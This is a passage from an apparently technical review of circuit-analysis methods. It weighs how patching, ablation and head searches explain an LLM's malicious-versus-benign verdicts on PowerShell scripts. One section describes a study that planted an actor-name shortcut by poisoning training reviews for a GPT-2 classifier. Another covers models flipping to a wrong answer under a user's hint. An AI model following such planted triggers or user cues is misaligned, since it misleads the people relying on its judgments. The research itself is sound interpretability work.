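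In the invented cases below, one head and one MLP layer help classify a malicious script. Neither adds anything to the margin when the model runs on the paired benign script. The last three columns give the change in the margin after patching.

| What the MLP layer does | Patch the head | Patch the MLP | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares: the head adds 3 points, but only by reading what the MLP wrote earlier | −3 | −3 | −3 |
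| Writes: the head adds 3 points, and the MLP adds 2 based on what other heads supplied | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Strengthens: the head adds 1 point, and the MLP adds 2 in response | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Opposes: the head adds 3 points, and the MLP subtracts 2 in response | −1 | +2 | −1 |

Patching the head captures everything a preparing MLP does through that head, because the head's output in the partner's run already reflects that MLP's effect there. It also captures strengthening and opposition by later MLP layers, because they recompute their outputs from the patched stream. It misses only the writing MLP's contribution, 2 points that still support the malicious verdict unless the researcher also patches that MLP or the heads that supply it.

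When a researcher patches a head, the measured effect includes the response of later MLP layers. A head that contributes 1 point directly is measured at 3 if those layers add 2, and a head that contributes 3 is measured at 1 if they subtract 2. To measure only the head's direct contribution, a researcher can patch it while holding the later MLP layers at their original outputs.

Running a circuit alone with the MLP layers on also hides their contribution. Suppose a head prepares the input that an MLP layer uses to produce 3 points. A circuit that lists only that head would reproduce all 3 points and look perfectly faithful, but it would produce nothing if the MLP layer were ablated too.

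Fetterman doesn't mention holding any MLP layers fixed, so the 77 percent of the margin that the minimal route removed in Foundation-Sec probably includes contributions from MLP layers before and after the heads. In this 32-layer network, 20 MLP layers run after the heads in layer 12.

MLP layers can't keep a verdict malicious without help from attention, though, because they don't move information between tokens. If an MLP layer at the last token still pushes the verdict towards malicious after the patch, the evidence must have reached it through an unpatched head. So if MLP layers explain the verdicts that stay malicious, the list must be missing some heads.

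### The signal reversal in Foundation-Sec

Fetterman examined rewritten malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec wrongly classifies as benign. The study found that the layer-12 heads still carry evidence that these scripts are malicious, but MLP computation before layer 13 reverses its effect. Fetterman attributes the reversal to a competing signal spread across MLP layers 0 to 12, not to any single layer, and leaves how the signal builds up to future work. In Llama, the residual stream at layer 13 stays on the malicious side for the same scripts.

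Most of the MLP layers run too early to invert the output of the layer-12 heads, which is what "reversal" suggests they do. Each block runs its heads before its MLP layer, so of the 13 MLP layers from 0 to 12, only the last comes after those heads. The other 12 can change what the heads read or add evidence alongside them. If the heads still carry evidence for malicious, these earlier layers are probably writing evidence for benign. Patching the layer-12 heads would leave that benign evidence in place.

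The experimental support is thin. Fetterman describes the mechanism in most detail for two groups of four scripts each. In one group, patching flipped all four verdicts, which Fetterman takes as a sign that the heads still respond to the malicious content. But he doesn't say which outputs the patch copied in. If they came from the correctly classified originals, the flips would suggest the heads had lost some of their evidence on the rewritten scripts, since replacing intact evidence with similar evidence should change little.

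Fetterman also argues that the difference between Foundation-Sec and Llama must come from how Foundation-Sec's MLP layers transform token embeddings, because both models split text into the same tokens. The shared tokeniser rules out tokenisation as the cause, but the two models' separate training could also have changed the embeddings themselves or the attention heads.

Even if Fetterman's account is correct, it doesn't explain the pairs that failed to flip. In those pairs, the verdict stayed malicious even though the patched heads supplied benign outputs (the patch probably ran in this direction). An MLP signal would have to push the verdict towards malicious to cause that, but in the reversal cases it pushes towards benign, which would make a flip to benign easier. Llama shows no reversal, yet it also kept its verdict on 38 of 74 pairs after the broadest patch.

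The reversal suggests that Foundation-Sec's MLP layers can outweigh the layer-12 heads on some scripts. No one has tested whether they do the same in the other direction on ordinary malicious scripts. One could check this by patching the MLP layers along with the heads and recording how much further each script's margin falls.

### Movie reviews: MLP layers that prepare

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) studied another text classifier and found MLP layers almost entirely in the preparing role. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into a small share of the training reviews, always with the same label, and the model learned to use the name as a shortcut. When about 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained such a name, inserting the "bad" actor into positive reviews reduced accuracy from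 84 to 54 percent, and inserting the "good" actor into negative reviews reduced it from 70 to 33 percent.

To trace the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues compared reviews containing the bad actor's name with the same reviews after replacing it with a random name of the same length. Path patching to the output identified a few heads in the last two of the model's 12 layers, mainly L11H2. No MLP layer had much direct effect on the margin.

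Eshuijs and colleagues then asked which earlier components supply information to these "label heads". An attention head computes keys, which help determine how much attention each token gets, and values, which contain the information it copies from the tokens it attends to. When they patched earlier components through the label heads' values, MLP layers had the largest effect, especially the first. Patching through the keys gave nearly the same result. They infer that MLP layers look up features of the name at the name's tokens, and that the label heads copy these features to the end of the prompt as evidence for a label.

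Their circuit consists of the first MLP layer and the label heads. They copied its activations from the runs with the bad actor into runs with a random name and measured how much of the change in accuracy returned:

| Reviews | Random name | Bad actor | Random name with the circuit patched in | Share of the change restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 57% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% | 69% |

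This circuit includes an MLP layer but still restores much less than the full effect. Part of the missing effect may come from the later MLP layers, which also fed the label heads but weren't in the circuit. If Eshuijs and colleagues had patched the label heads' whole outputs instead, those layers' contribution would have counted towards the heads, and a circuit with fewer components might have restored a larger share of the effect.

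Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points. Ablating the label heads reduced that loss to 6 points and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than 1 point, so these heads implement most of the shortcut and contribute little to the model's ordinary sentiment classification.

The comparison with PowerShell is limited for two reasons. First, the patching experiments changed only a name in the review, whereas the PowerShell script pairs differ in far more. The finding that no MLP layer writes much to the output therefore applies only to the name's influence, and other MLP layers could still help to judge the rest of the review. Second, the label heads come so late that only one or two MLP layers remain to transform their output, compared with 20 after the layer-12 heads in the PowerShell models.

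### Multiple choice: MLP layers that write

MLP layers made a much larger direct contribution to the answer in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the model picks A, B, C or D in multiple-choice questions. They calculated each component's direct contribution to the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average of the four letters. Of the components with a positive effect, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80 percent of the total.

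Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and only 80 MLP layers, so this group contains under 1 percent of the heads but 16 percent of the MLP layers. An MLP layer is a much larger unit than a head, and perhaps only a few of its neurons matter. Most of the 13 MLP layers in the group specialised in one or two letters. They raised the logit strongly when one of those letters was correct, but had little effect or even a harmful one when another letter was correct.

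Lieberum and colleagues patched in the activations of all 45 components from a question with a different correct answer, and this recovered most of the model's accuracy on that answer. They don't report the same test with only the 32 heads, which would have shown how much a list of heads alone misses.

The MLP layers also prepared information for the heads. One group of heads attends from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and raises its logit. Preliminary experiments indicated that many early and middle MLP layers wrote the information those heads copy.

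Some components may also counteract others. Patching either of the two components with the largest direct effects changed the logits by much less than expected from those effects. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later parts of the model may weaken overconfident answers, but they didn't test this, and they note that mixing activations from two prompts could have distorted the result.

### Circuits made of neurons

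Treating a whole MLP layer as one component hides how few of its neurons a task may need. Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1-8B computes 14,336 hidden values, one per neuron, then mixes them into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues built circuits from the hidden values. Circuits built from the mixed outputs, which earlier comparisons had used, were about 100 times larger at similar scores.

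The task was subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it helps to explain the difference in margin between the two prompts:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the changed prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes with the neuron's activation. They calculated it with RelP, an attribution method that holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the activation function constant. This simplifies the network enough for one backward pass to score every neuron. Where two signals are multiplied, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting their joint effect twice.

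These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model, using mean ablation. For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and a near-perfect complement ratio. The main results also held in two Gemma 2 models.

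Specifying how the neurons connect took far more detail. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

The evaluation behind these scores ablated only neurons and left the attention heads running, so the scores credit the neurons with work that the heads do, just as evaluating a head-level circuit by ablating only heads credits the heads with work that the neurons do.

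A larger circuit of 500 MLP neurons handles sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". At "secretaries" and "near", the top neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to features such as whether a noun is plural. At "cars", where the model has to produce the verb, they are mostly in the last few layers and relate to the form of the verb. Only attention can carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the position of "cars". The circuit lists only neurons, so it omits this step between the two groups.

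Arora and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Fetterman's experiments, on 50 questions about state capitals. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. So even a single MLP neuron well after layer 12 can determine this model's answer, at least on a simple factual task. Nobody has published a comparable neuron-level circuit for the PowerShell verdicts.

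### Attribution graphs that left out attention

Attribution graphs also describe MLP computation in detail, but early versions did not explain attention, whereas a list of heads omits the MLPs. To build a graph, researchers train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's nodes are the active features, and its connections show how strongly one feature influences another. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of these features are essentially single neurons.

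The method freezes each head's attention pattern (the weights that determine how much it takes from each token) to make the influences easy to calculate. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the direct effects are exact for the simplified model but ignore how features change the attention patterns. The graph can therefore show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token.

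Researchers at Anthropic, who had developed these graphs, acknowledged that this made them useless for many prompts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before normalisation, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream *x*₁ at the token doing the attending and *x*₂ at the token it may attend to, through a fixed matrix *W*:

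score = *x*₁ᵀ *W* *x*₂

If each stream is approximately a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and approximation errors. The largest terms show which features made the head attend to that token. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. They needed features at every layer to do this, because the number of possible chains of heads between two layers grows exponentially with the distance between them.

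One example is a yes-or-no classification. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph contained strong connections from the word "banana", and the features involved didn't make clear why the answers differed. The difference was in the attention heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that determine where these heads attend flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

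Even with the repair, explaining a head's score for one token doesn't fully explain why it gave the others little attention, because a head divides a fixed amount of attention among all tokens. The new graphs also no longer treat the MLP steps as linear, which makes explanations of those steps less reliable on other prompts.

Papers on attribution graphs also report a "completeness score". In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, it measures how much of the influence in a graph runs through features rather than error terms, which cover whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. This has little to do with the completeness of a circuit, since a graph with frozen attention could get a perfect score without explaining any attention patterns.

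Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 to use attention more sparingly. On average, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than the original to account for 90 percent of the influence that attention carries between features. It needed five heads to complete "The opposite of 'large' is", while the original needed more than forty.

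## Heads left off the list

A search for circuit heads usually scores every head and keeps the highest scorers. Whether a head is kept depends on the scoring method, the cut-off and the layers searched, as well as on what the head does. Some of the verdicts that stayed malicious after Fetterman's patches may have depended on heads that the search left out.

### How a search misses heads

The simplest reason heads are left off is that the cut-off is set too high, which is how Ye and colleagues missed six heads in their addition circuit. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, had the same problem with prompts that put a peach in a box, add a watch and then ask what the box contains. They ranked heads by path patching and cut the list at its "elbow", where the scores level off. In Gemma-2-2B this gave 33 heads for retrieving the added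 object, but those heads alone were much less accurate than the full model. They then extended the list until the circuit reached 90 percent of the model's accuracy, which took eight more heads.

A ranking can also miss heads that matter for a task if its score measures something else. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ranked the 384 heads of Pythia 410M by how varied their outputs were during training. A high rank shows that a head responds to content, but not which task it helps with. Xu then tested induction, the task of predicting B at the end of a sequence like "A B … A". Eleven heads attended to the first B at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position, but only three of them were in the top 30 of the ranking. Ablating the six top-ranked heads cut induction accuracy by 43 percent, while ablating the eleven cut it to zero.

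One of the eleven, L11H14, attends mainly to the first token of the text, but ablating it alone halved the model's induction accuracy. A search that gave each head a single role would have listed it only as a first-token head.

Some searches cover only part of the network. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for heads that make a model follow a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question. They first searched layers 8 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, then extended the search to layer 26 after seeing the results. The five heads they name for this model are all in layers 21 to 26, so the original search could not have found them.

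Testing heads one at a time misses joint effects. Xu trained a small model, with 51 million parameters, to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text, and ablated four heads in its first layer:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | |
| L0H3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| L0H6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| L0H14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| L0H15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | −0.4 |

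The four separate drops add up to 36.6 points, about half of the joint drop. A rule that kept only heads with separate drops of at least 5 points would have left out L0H3 and L0H6. Xu describes the four heads as redundant, but heads that simply add to the margin could produce the same pattern.

Xu also trained a second copy of the model from a different random start. In this copy, the ranking selected four heads in the last two layers, and ablating them cut accuracy from 52.6 to 27.3 percent. Ablating the same four first-layer heads as in the original model, which the ranking had not selected in this copy, cut accuracy to 25.1 percent. These unlisted heads apparently mattered as much as the listed ones, although Xu's random control for this copy covers only the late layers.

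### Errors from gradient estimates

Patching every head separately takes many runs, so some researchers estimate each head's effect by multiplying the change in its output by the gradient, much as Arora and colleagues scored neurons. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the head's outputs on the two prompts.

Suppose a later component adds a head's output to the margin, but limits the amount added to between 0 and 1 points. If the head outputs 3, a small change in its output has no effect, so the gradient and the head's score are both zero, even though replacing the 3 with 0 would lower the margin by 1 point. Attention weights can level off in a similar way, because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token hardly responds to a slightly stronger signal.

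The estimate can also be too high. If the head contributes 0.9 points on one prompt and −3 on the other, the estimated effect is 3.9 points, but the true effect is 0.9. In a ranking with a fixed number of places, such a head can displace a head with a larger true effect.

The search methods Fetterman describes don't use gradients, so these errors probably did not affect the PowerShell list, but the other causes could have. Fetterman looked for heads that attended to suspicious commands or pushed the residual stream towards "malicious", and these criteria could miss a head that contributes in some other way.

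### Heads that work against the answer

Many searches keep only heads that support the correct answer. Tang and colleagues discarded all heads with scores of one sign before looking for the elbow. In Gemma-2-2B, their circuit for retrieving the object that was in the box from the start outperformed the full model. They infer that some of the omitted heads suppress this object, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The omitted heads might instead raise the logits of competing words, which would affect the accuracy measure in the same way.

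Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested such opposing heads directly. They gave the model Qwen3-4B sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and asked it to label a new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels of examples from the same class as the new sentence and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to choose whichever label occurred last.

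Mean-ablating 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 points, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by only 0.22. A search for heads whose removal lowers the margin would therefore miss all the brakes. They are still part of how the model classifies, because without them it is biased towards the most recent label.

Leaving opposing heads off the list makes a circuit look better when it runs alone. How opposing heads affect a flip rate depends on what they respond to. In the invented cases below, the listed heads contribute +4 to the margin on a malicious script and −4 on its benign partner. An opposing head contributes −2 on the malicious script and +2 on the benign one. The last two columns give the drop in the malicious script's margin.

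| What the opposing head responds to | Patch the listed heads | Patch the opposing head too |
|---|---|---|
| The listed heads, cancelling half of what they write | 4 points | 4 points |
| The script itself | 8 points | 4 points |

In the first case, the opposing head recomputes after the patch and switches from −2 to +2, which offsets half of the 8 points that the listed heads lose. Patching that head too changes nothing. In the second case, patching the head changes its −2 to +2, which works against the flip.

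Opposing heads can explain why patching the listed heads has a smaller effect than their own contributions suggest, but adding them to the patched set would not raise the flip rate of 15 to 49 percent in either case.

In Foundation-Sec, L12H2 may be an opposing head on some scripts, because patching it along with the four-head bundle apparently produced fewer flips than patching the bundle alone. But disabling it along with the bundle lowered the average margin slightly more than disabling the bundle alone, so it seems to support the malicious verdict on average.

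### Induction heads in Pythia 1B

If a list omits heads that matter, adding them should increase the effect of an intervention. How quickly the effect grows shows how concentrated a circuit is, at least by that measure. Xu tested this for induction in Pythia 1B by gradually lowering the attention a head needed to qualify, then setting the outputs of all qualifying heads to zero:

| Heads ablated | Correct predictions out of 2,000 | Loss of accuracy |
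|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| 3 | 5 | 94% |
| 6 | 1 | 99% |
| 11 | 0 | 100% |

The counts follow from Xu's accuracies, which start at only 4.05 percent, so the difference between 99 and 100 percent is a single prediction. After the first three heads, accuracy has almost no room left to fall, so the other eight might contribute substantially to the margin with little visible effect on accuracy.

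Three random heads from the same layers left accuracy slightly above its starting level, which suggests that the first result depends on these particular heads. Results for random sets of 11 heads varied widely. Xu's original random set raised accuracy to 36 percent, and eight further sets gave accuracies between 0.65 and 28.3 percent. The lowest was 84 percent below the starting level, while other sets raised accuracy several times over. Xu found no consistent explanation for the variation.

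A 94 percent loss also doesn't show that the list of three heads is complete. In Pythia 1B, ablating eight other heads, which attend to the previous token, reduced induction accuracy to zero. Induction heads use the output of these eight heads, so induction fails if either group is missing.

Two other models with about a billion active parameters needed even fewer heads. Two heads accounted for 95 percent of OLMo 1B's accuracy, which was only 1 percent to begin with, and four accounted for all of OLMoE's. But in OLMoE, a control with four random heads from the same layers also cut accuracy by 73 percent.

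### The cue-following circuit

Gupta and colleagues used patching instead of ablation. They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a cue toward a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switched to that answer, they replaced selected heads' outputs at the last token with those from the prompt without the cue. The recovery rate is the share of these switches in which patching restored the correct answer.

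They ranked heads by how many answers each restored by itself, then patched the top eight or sixteen together. The results cover four types of cue, mostly on questions they had not used to select the heads.

| Model | Top 8 heads | Top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8 percent. In Llama, about a fifth of the test flips were also used to select the heads, so the 92 percent figure may be slightly too high.

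Llama's curve is almost flat after eight heads, while Gemma-2-9B gains 19 points from the next eight. Qwen-2.5-14B starts lowest and still keeps 42 percent of its wrong answers after sixteen. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Qwen's cue-following is more spread out. They ranked its heads on only two of the four cue types, so they may have missed some useful heads. But when they left one cue type out of the selection in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the chosen heads still restored 60 to 98 percent of the answers for that type. The limited ranking is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Qwen keeps so many wrong answers.

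Individual heads may matter little even where eight heads restore most answers. In four of five models, mean-ablating the most important of 40 to 50 candidate heads reduced cue-following by at most 1 percentage point more than ablating a random head.

### The in-context learning circuit

The circuit that Gao and Gao found depends on many more heads. In Qwen3-4B, ablating any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 points. Ablating twenty together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

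Gao and Gao also split the margin into the direct contributions of each head and MLP layer to the two labels' logits. No head contributed more than 0.2 points. When the correct class changed, 14 heads accounted for half of the resulting change in these direct contributions, and 46 for 80 percent. Those 46 are only 4 percent of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads, but far more than a four-head bundle.

The same circuit looks much more concentrated at an earlier step. Two heads, L22H10 and L23H26, write the class of the new sentence to the last token, where many later heads read it. Patching only these two heads from a prompt whose new sentence belonged to the other class produced 40 percent of the full change in margin. Two heads can have such a large effect because dozens of unlisted heads respond to them.

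By cutting connections, Gao and Gao found that only about 60 percent of the change caused by switching the class passes through the reader heads. This is the share that travels along certain paths, so the reader heads alone would not necessarily keep 60 percent of the margin.

### Searching for minimal sufficient sets

These curves come from adding heads in ranked order. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, instead removed heads to find a minimal set sufficient for a task. They tested Gemma-9B on three yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, an equation is correct or a short arithmetic story adds up.

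Let *M* be the set of all heads, *H* the proposed set, *B* the model without the layers that seem to matter most, and *S* a score for how well the model separates right from wrong examples. The threshold is

*U* = *S*(*B*) + *ε* [*S*(*M*) − *S*(*B*)]

For every subset *H*′ that contains exactly *K* heads of *H*, the model must satisfy

*S*((*M* ∖ *H*) ∪ *H*′) ≥ *U*

The definition requires that, after *H* is removed, putting back any *K* of its heads restores enough of the performance. Under a literal reading, any set of exactly *K* heads passes, because putting all of them back restores the full model. The definition must therefore also require that the model does poorly without *H*, which Chowdhary and colleagues list as a property of the circuit.

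The experiments used *K* = 10 and *ε* = 0.25, so ten heads counted as "sufficient" if they restored a quarter of the gap between the score without the important layers and the score with them. If those scores are 60 and 100 percent, the ten heads only have to raise the score to 70 percent.

Chowdhary and colleagues based the score on a separate linear classifier, not the model's own answers. They trained the classifier on the final layer's output, reduced to at most five dimensions. A set of heads can therefore pass if the relevant information reaches the final layer, even if the model would still answer incorrectly.

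The search first removes windows of five neighbouring layers to find which ones matter. It then draws ten random subsets, each with half of the candidate heads, and tests each subset without the other candidates. If the worst subset falls below the threshold, the search discards every head in it. Otherwise it halves the subset size and tries again, down to ten heads. This procedure could discard an important head if its subset lacks another head it depends on.

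The search selected heads mostly in early layers for grammar, in both early and late layers for word problems, and throughout the network for equations. The tasks shared some heads, but each also had strong heads of its own. The selected heads may be useful candidates, but passing this test does not show whether they account for most of a classification.

### Different measures of concentration

The percentages for these circuits answer different questions from the PowerShell flip rates:

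| Experiment | What happens to the heads | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetterman, Llama | Patched from a script with the opposite verdict | Verdicts that change | 15–49% |
| Xu, Pythia 1B | Set to zero | Loss of a 4.05% accuracy | 94–100% with 3–11 heads |
| Gupta and colleagues, three models | Patched from the same question without a cue | Cue-induced flips reversed | 69–92% with 8 heads |
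| Gao and Gao, Qwen3-4B | Measured without an intervention | Share of the change in direct contributions | 50% with 14 heads, 80% with 46 |

The Pythia result is the hardest to compare because Xu's ablation succeeds if the model stops giving the one correct token out of its whole vocabulary, while Fetterman's patches succeed only if the model switches from one of two labels to the other. Disrupting an answer is usually easier than replacing it with a particular alternative.

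The in-context learning percentages don't depend on crossing a threshold, so they are closer to a share of the margin than to a flip rate. They also leave out a head's effects through later components, which patching and ablation include. This difference can be large. Gao and Gao predicted from the direct contributions that ablating the seven heads that contributed most in the last six layers would lower a margin of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The measured drop was 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero.

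The cue-following result is the closest comparison, since it also counts changed answers after patching. The model at the top of that table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also the one Fetterman studied. Eight heads restored 92 percent of its answers, while the broadest PowerShell set changed 49 percent of its verdicts. A few heads can therefore carry most of an influence on Llama's answers, so its low flip rates on PowerShell are not simply a general property of the model.

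The cue-following experiment was easier in two ways, though. First, a question contains the same evidence for the correct answer with or without the cue, so the unpatched components help restore that answer once the cue's influence is gone. In a PowerShell pair, the unpatched components still carry evidence from the malicious script and work against the flip. Second, Gupta and colleagues selected heads by the number of answers the heads restored and then measured the same thing, whereas Fetterman's search did not select directly for flips.

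### Llama's rise from 11 to 36 flips

As Fetterman patched wider sets of heads in Llama, the number of flips rose from 11 to 18 to 36 out of 74. The average drop in the margin also grew, so the narrower sets probably left out heads that matter. But without the number of heads in each set, we can't plot flips against set size. If the widest set has 12 heads, patching a few more might flip many of the remaining scripts, whereas if it has 200, a fifth of the model's heads, then patching even that many leaves about half of the verdicts unchanged.

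Adding almost any heads would also increase flips somewhat. Patching all 1,024 heads at the last token would flip every pair that the model classified correctly, so flips must increase at some point as heads are added. In the cue-following experiment, going from eight random heads to sixteen raised the average recovery rate from 2–5 percent to 3–8 percent. A comparison with random sets of the same sizes would show how much of Llama's rise comes from choosing the right heads, but Fetterman doesn't report one.

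Reaching 100 percent would not show that the heads themselves supplied all the missing evidence, because patching enough heads also replaces the contributions of MLP layers not on the list.

The number of flips may stop rising well before that point. The 38 scripts that kept their verdict could have started with much larger margins than the others, so that each additional head would shrink those margins without flipping the verdict. In Foundation-Sec, the number of flips barely changed between the minimal set and the wider ones.

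Patching more heads can have a smaller effect. When Gupta and colleagues tested the cue-following circuit on open questions, patching the whole circuit in Llama restored 4 of 56 answers, while patching only its "writers" restored 10. Writers are the heads that restore many answers but attend mostly to tokens other than the cued letter.

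## When different inputs use different components

A circuit may explain nearly all of a model's behavior on some inputs and very little on others. If the model uses the circuit's heads to classify some PowerShell scripts and different components to classify the rest, an overall flip rate of 30 percent is an average of two different rates, one for each group of scripts.

### A mixture of two groups

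Suppose a researcher patches one set of heads on 100 malicious scripts, and 40 verdicts flip. Two hypothetical models could both give this result. In the first, 40 scripts depend on the patched heads and 60 depend on other components. In the second, patching the heads shifts every script's score by the same amount, but the scores start at different distances from zero, so only 40 cross it.

| Model and group | Scripts | Margin before | Drop | Margin after | Flips |
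|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms: scripts that use the patched heads | 40 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 40 |
| Two mechanisms: scripts that use other components | 60 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| One mechanism: scripts with small margins | 40 | 1 | 2.7 | −1.7 | 40 |
| One mechanism: scripts with large margins | 60 | 7 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0 |

The average margin falls from 4.6 to 1.9 in both models, so the flip rate and the average drop together aren't enough to tell the models apart. The drops for individual scripts are enough, because they are all 2.7 points in the model with one mechanism and either 6 or 0.5 points in the model with two.

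A mixture of inputs also affects which heads a search finds, because ranking heads by average effect favours those that matter for the larger group. Only 7 of the 293 PowerShell pairs belong to the -EncodedCommand family. A head that contributed 5 points on each of those 7 pairs and nothing on the rest would average 0.12 points overall, and most cut-offs would exclude it.

### Differences between the PowerShell families

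The flip rates for Foundation-Sec's four-head bundle differ between command families, mainly because DownloadFile's rate is only 16 percent. Excluding DownloadFile and the very small -EncodedCommand family, the rates for the remaining five range from 34 to 56 percent. If all five had the same true rate and the pairs were independent, a spread at least this wide would occur by chance about half the time.

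There were no flips in -EncodedCommand, but seven pairs are too few to infer much about its mechanism. The margin dropped by an average of 1.27 points in -EncodedCommand and 1.29 in FromBase64String, so the heads do seem to affect the -EncodedCommand scripts.

DownloadFile scripts may flip less often because they start with larger margins, but Fetterman doesn't report starting margins by family. If the bundle removed the same 81 percent of the average margin in every family, the DownloadFile scripts would have started at about 6.2 points on average and all the others at about 3.2. A gap of that size is plausible and could explain the low flip rate without a second mechanism.

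The relative effects of the four sets of heads vary little between families, which suggests that the families rely on these heads in similar proportions. In every family, the "H28-free" set lowered the margin 81 to 95 percent as much as the four-head bundle did, and the minimal route lowered it 87 to 111 percent as much. This is only weak evidence for a single mechanism, because all four sets include L12H15 and L12H4, and none tests a route through entirely different heads.

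Fetterman found one clear difference between families in how Foundation-Sec uses the commands themselves. Replacing a command's token embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary usually lowered the malicious margin. For Invoke-WebRequest, it raised the margin by an average of 1.13 points, with increases in about three-quarters of the scripts. In Llama, the same replacement lowered the margin by 1.60 points. Foundation-Sec therefore seems to treat this command as a sign of a benign script and to rely on other evidence for the malicious verdict. Patching the four-head bundle still flipped 47 percent of Invoke-WebRequest pairs, a rate similar to that of most other families, so the other evidence may pass through the same heads.

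### Circuits that combine two mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed that a search can merge two mechanisms into one circuit without losing faithfulness. They used EAP-IG, a version of the gradient method EAP that averages gradients over several points between the original and altered inputs. Each circuit kept the highest-scoring 5 percent of connections.

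The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two PowerShell models. The two tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box.

| Inputs used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but on each task the mixed circuit does at least as well as the circuit made for that task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 percent occur in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. High faithfulness on a whole test set is therefore not evidence that the model processes all the inputs the same way.

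Patching a combined circuit like this could flip the model's classification of both kinds of input. A mixture of mechanisms lowers the flip rate only if the search misses components needed for one kind.

### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. For example, some variants of the "Mary and John" task had three people instead of two. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant and 200 others to test it.

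Let *f*(*C*, *D*) be the faithfulness of circuit *C* on test set *D*. The loss from using variant *i*'s circuit on variant *j* is

*f*(*Cⱼ*, *Dⱼ*) − *f*(*Cᵢ*, *Dⱼ*)

The circuit "transfers" if this loss is no larger than the random variation between samples of test prompts.

| Model | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26 | 37 | 3 |
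| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 43 | 3 |
| All 136 pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits were much less faithful on other variants of their task. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the prompt asked about that object but 0.27 when it asked about the eighth.

The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because a circuit for a hard variant may contain everything an easier one needs. In Llama, for instance, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two didn't work for sums of three. Repeated searches on the same variant can also differ considerably, and the threshold for transfer doesn't account for this.

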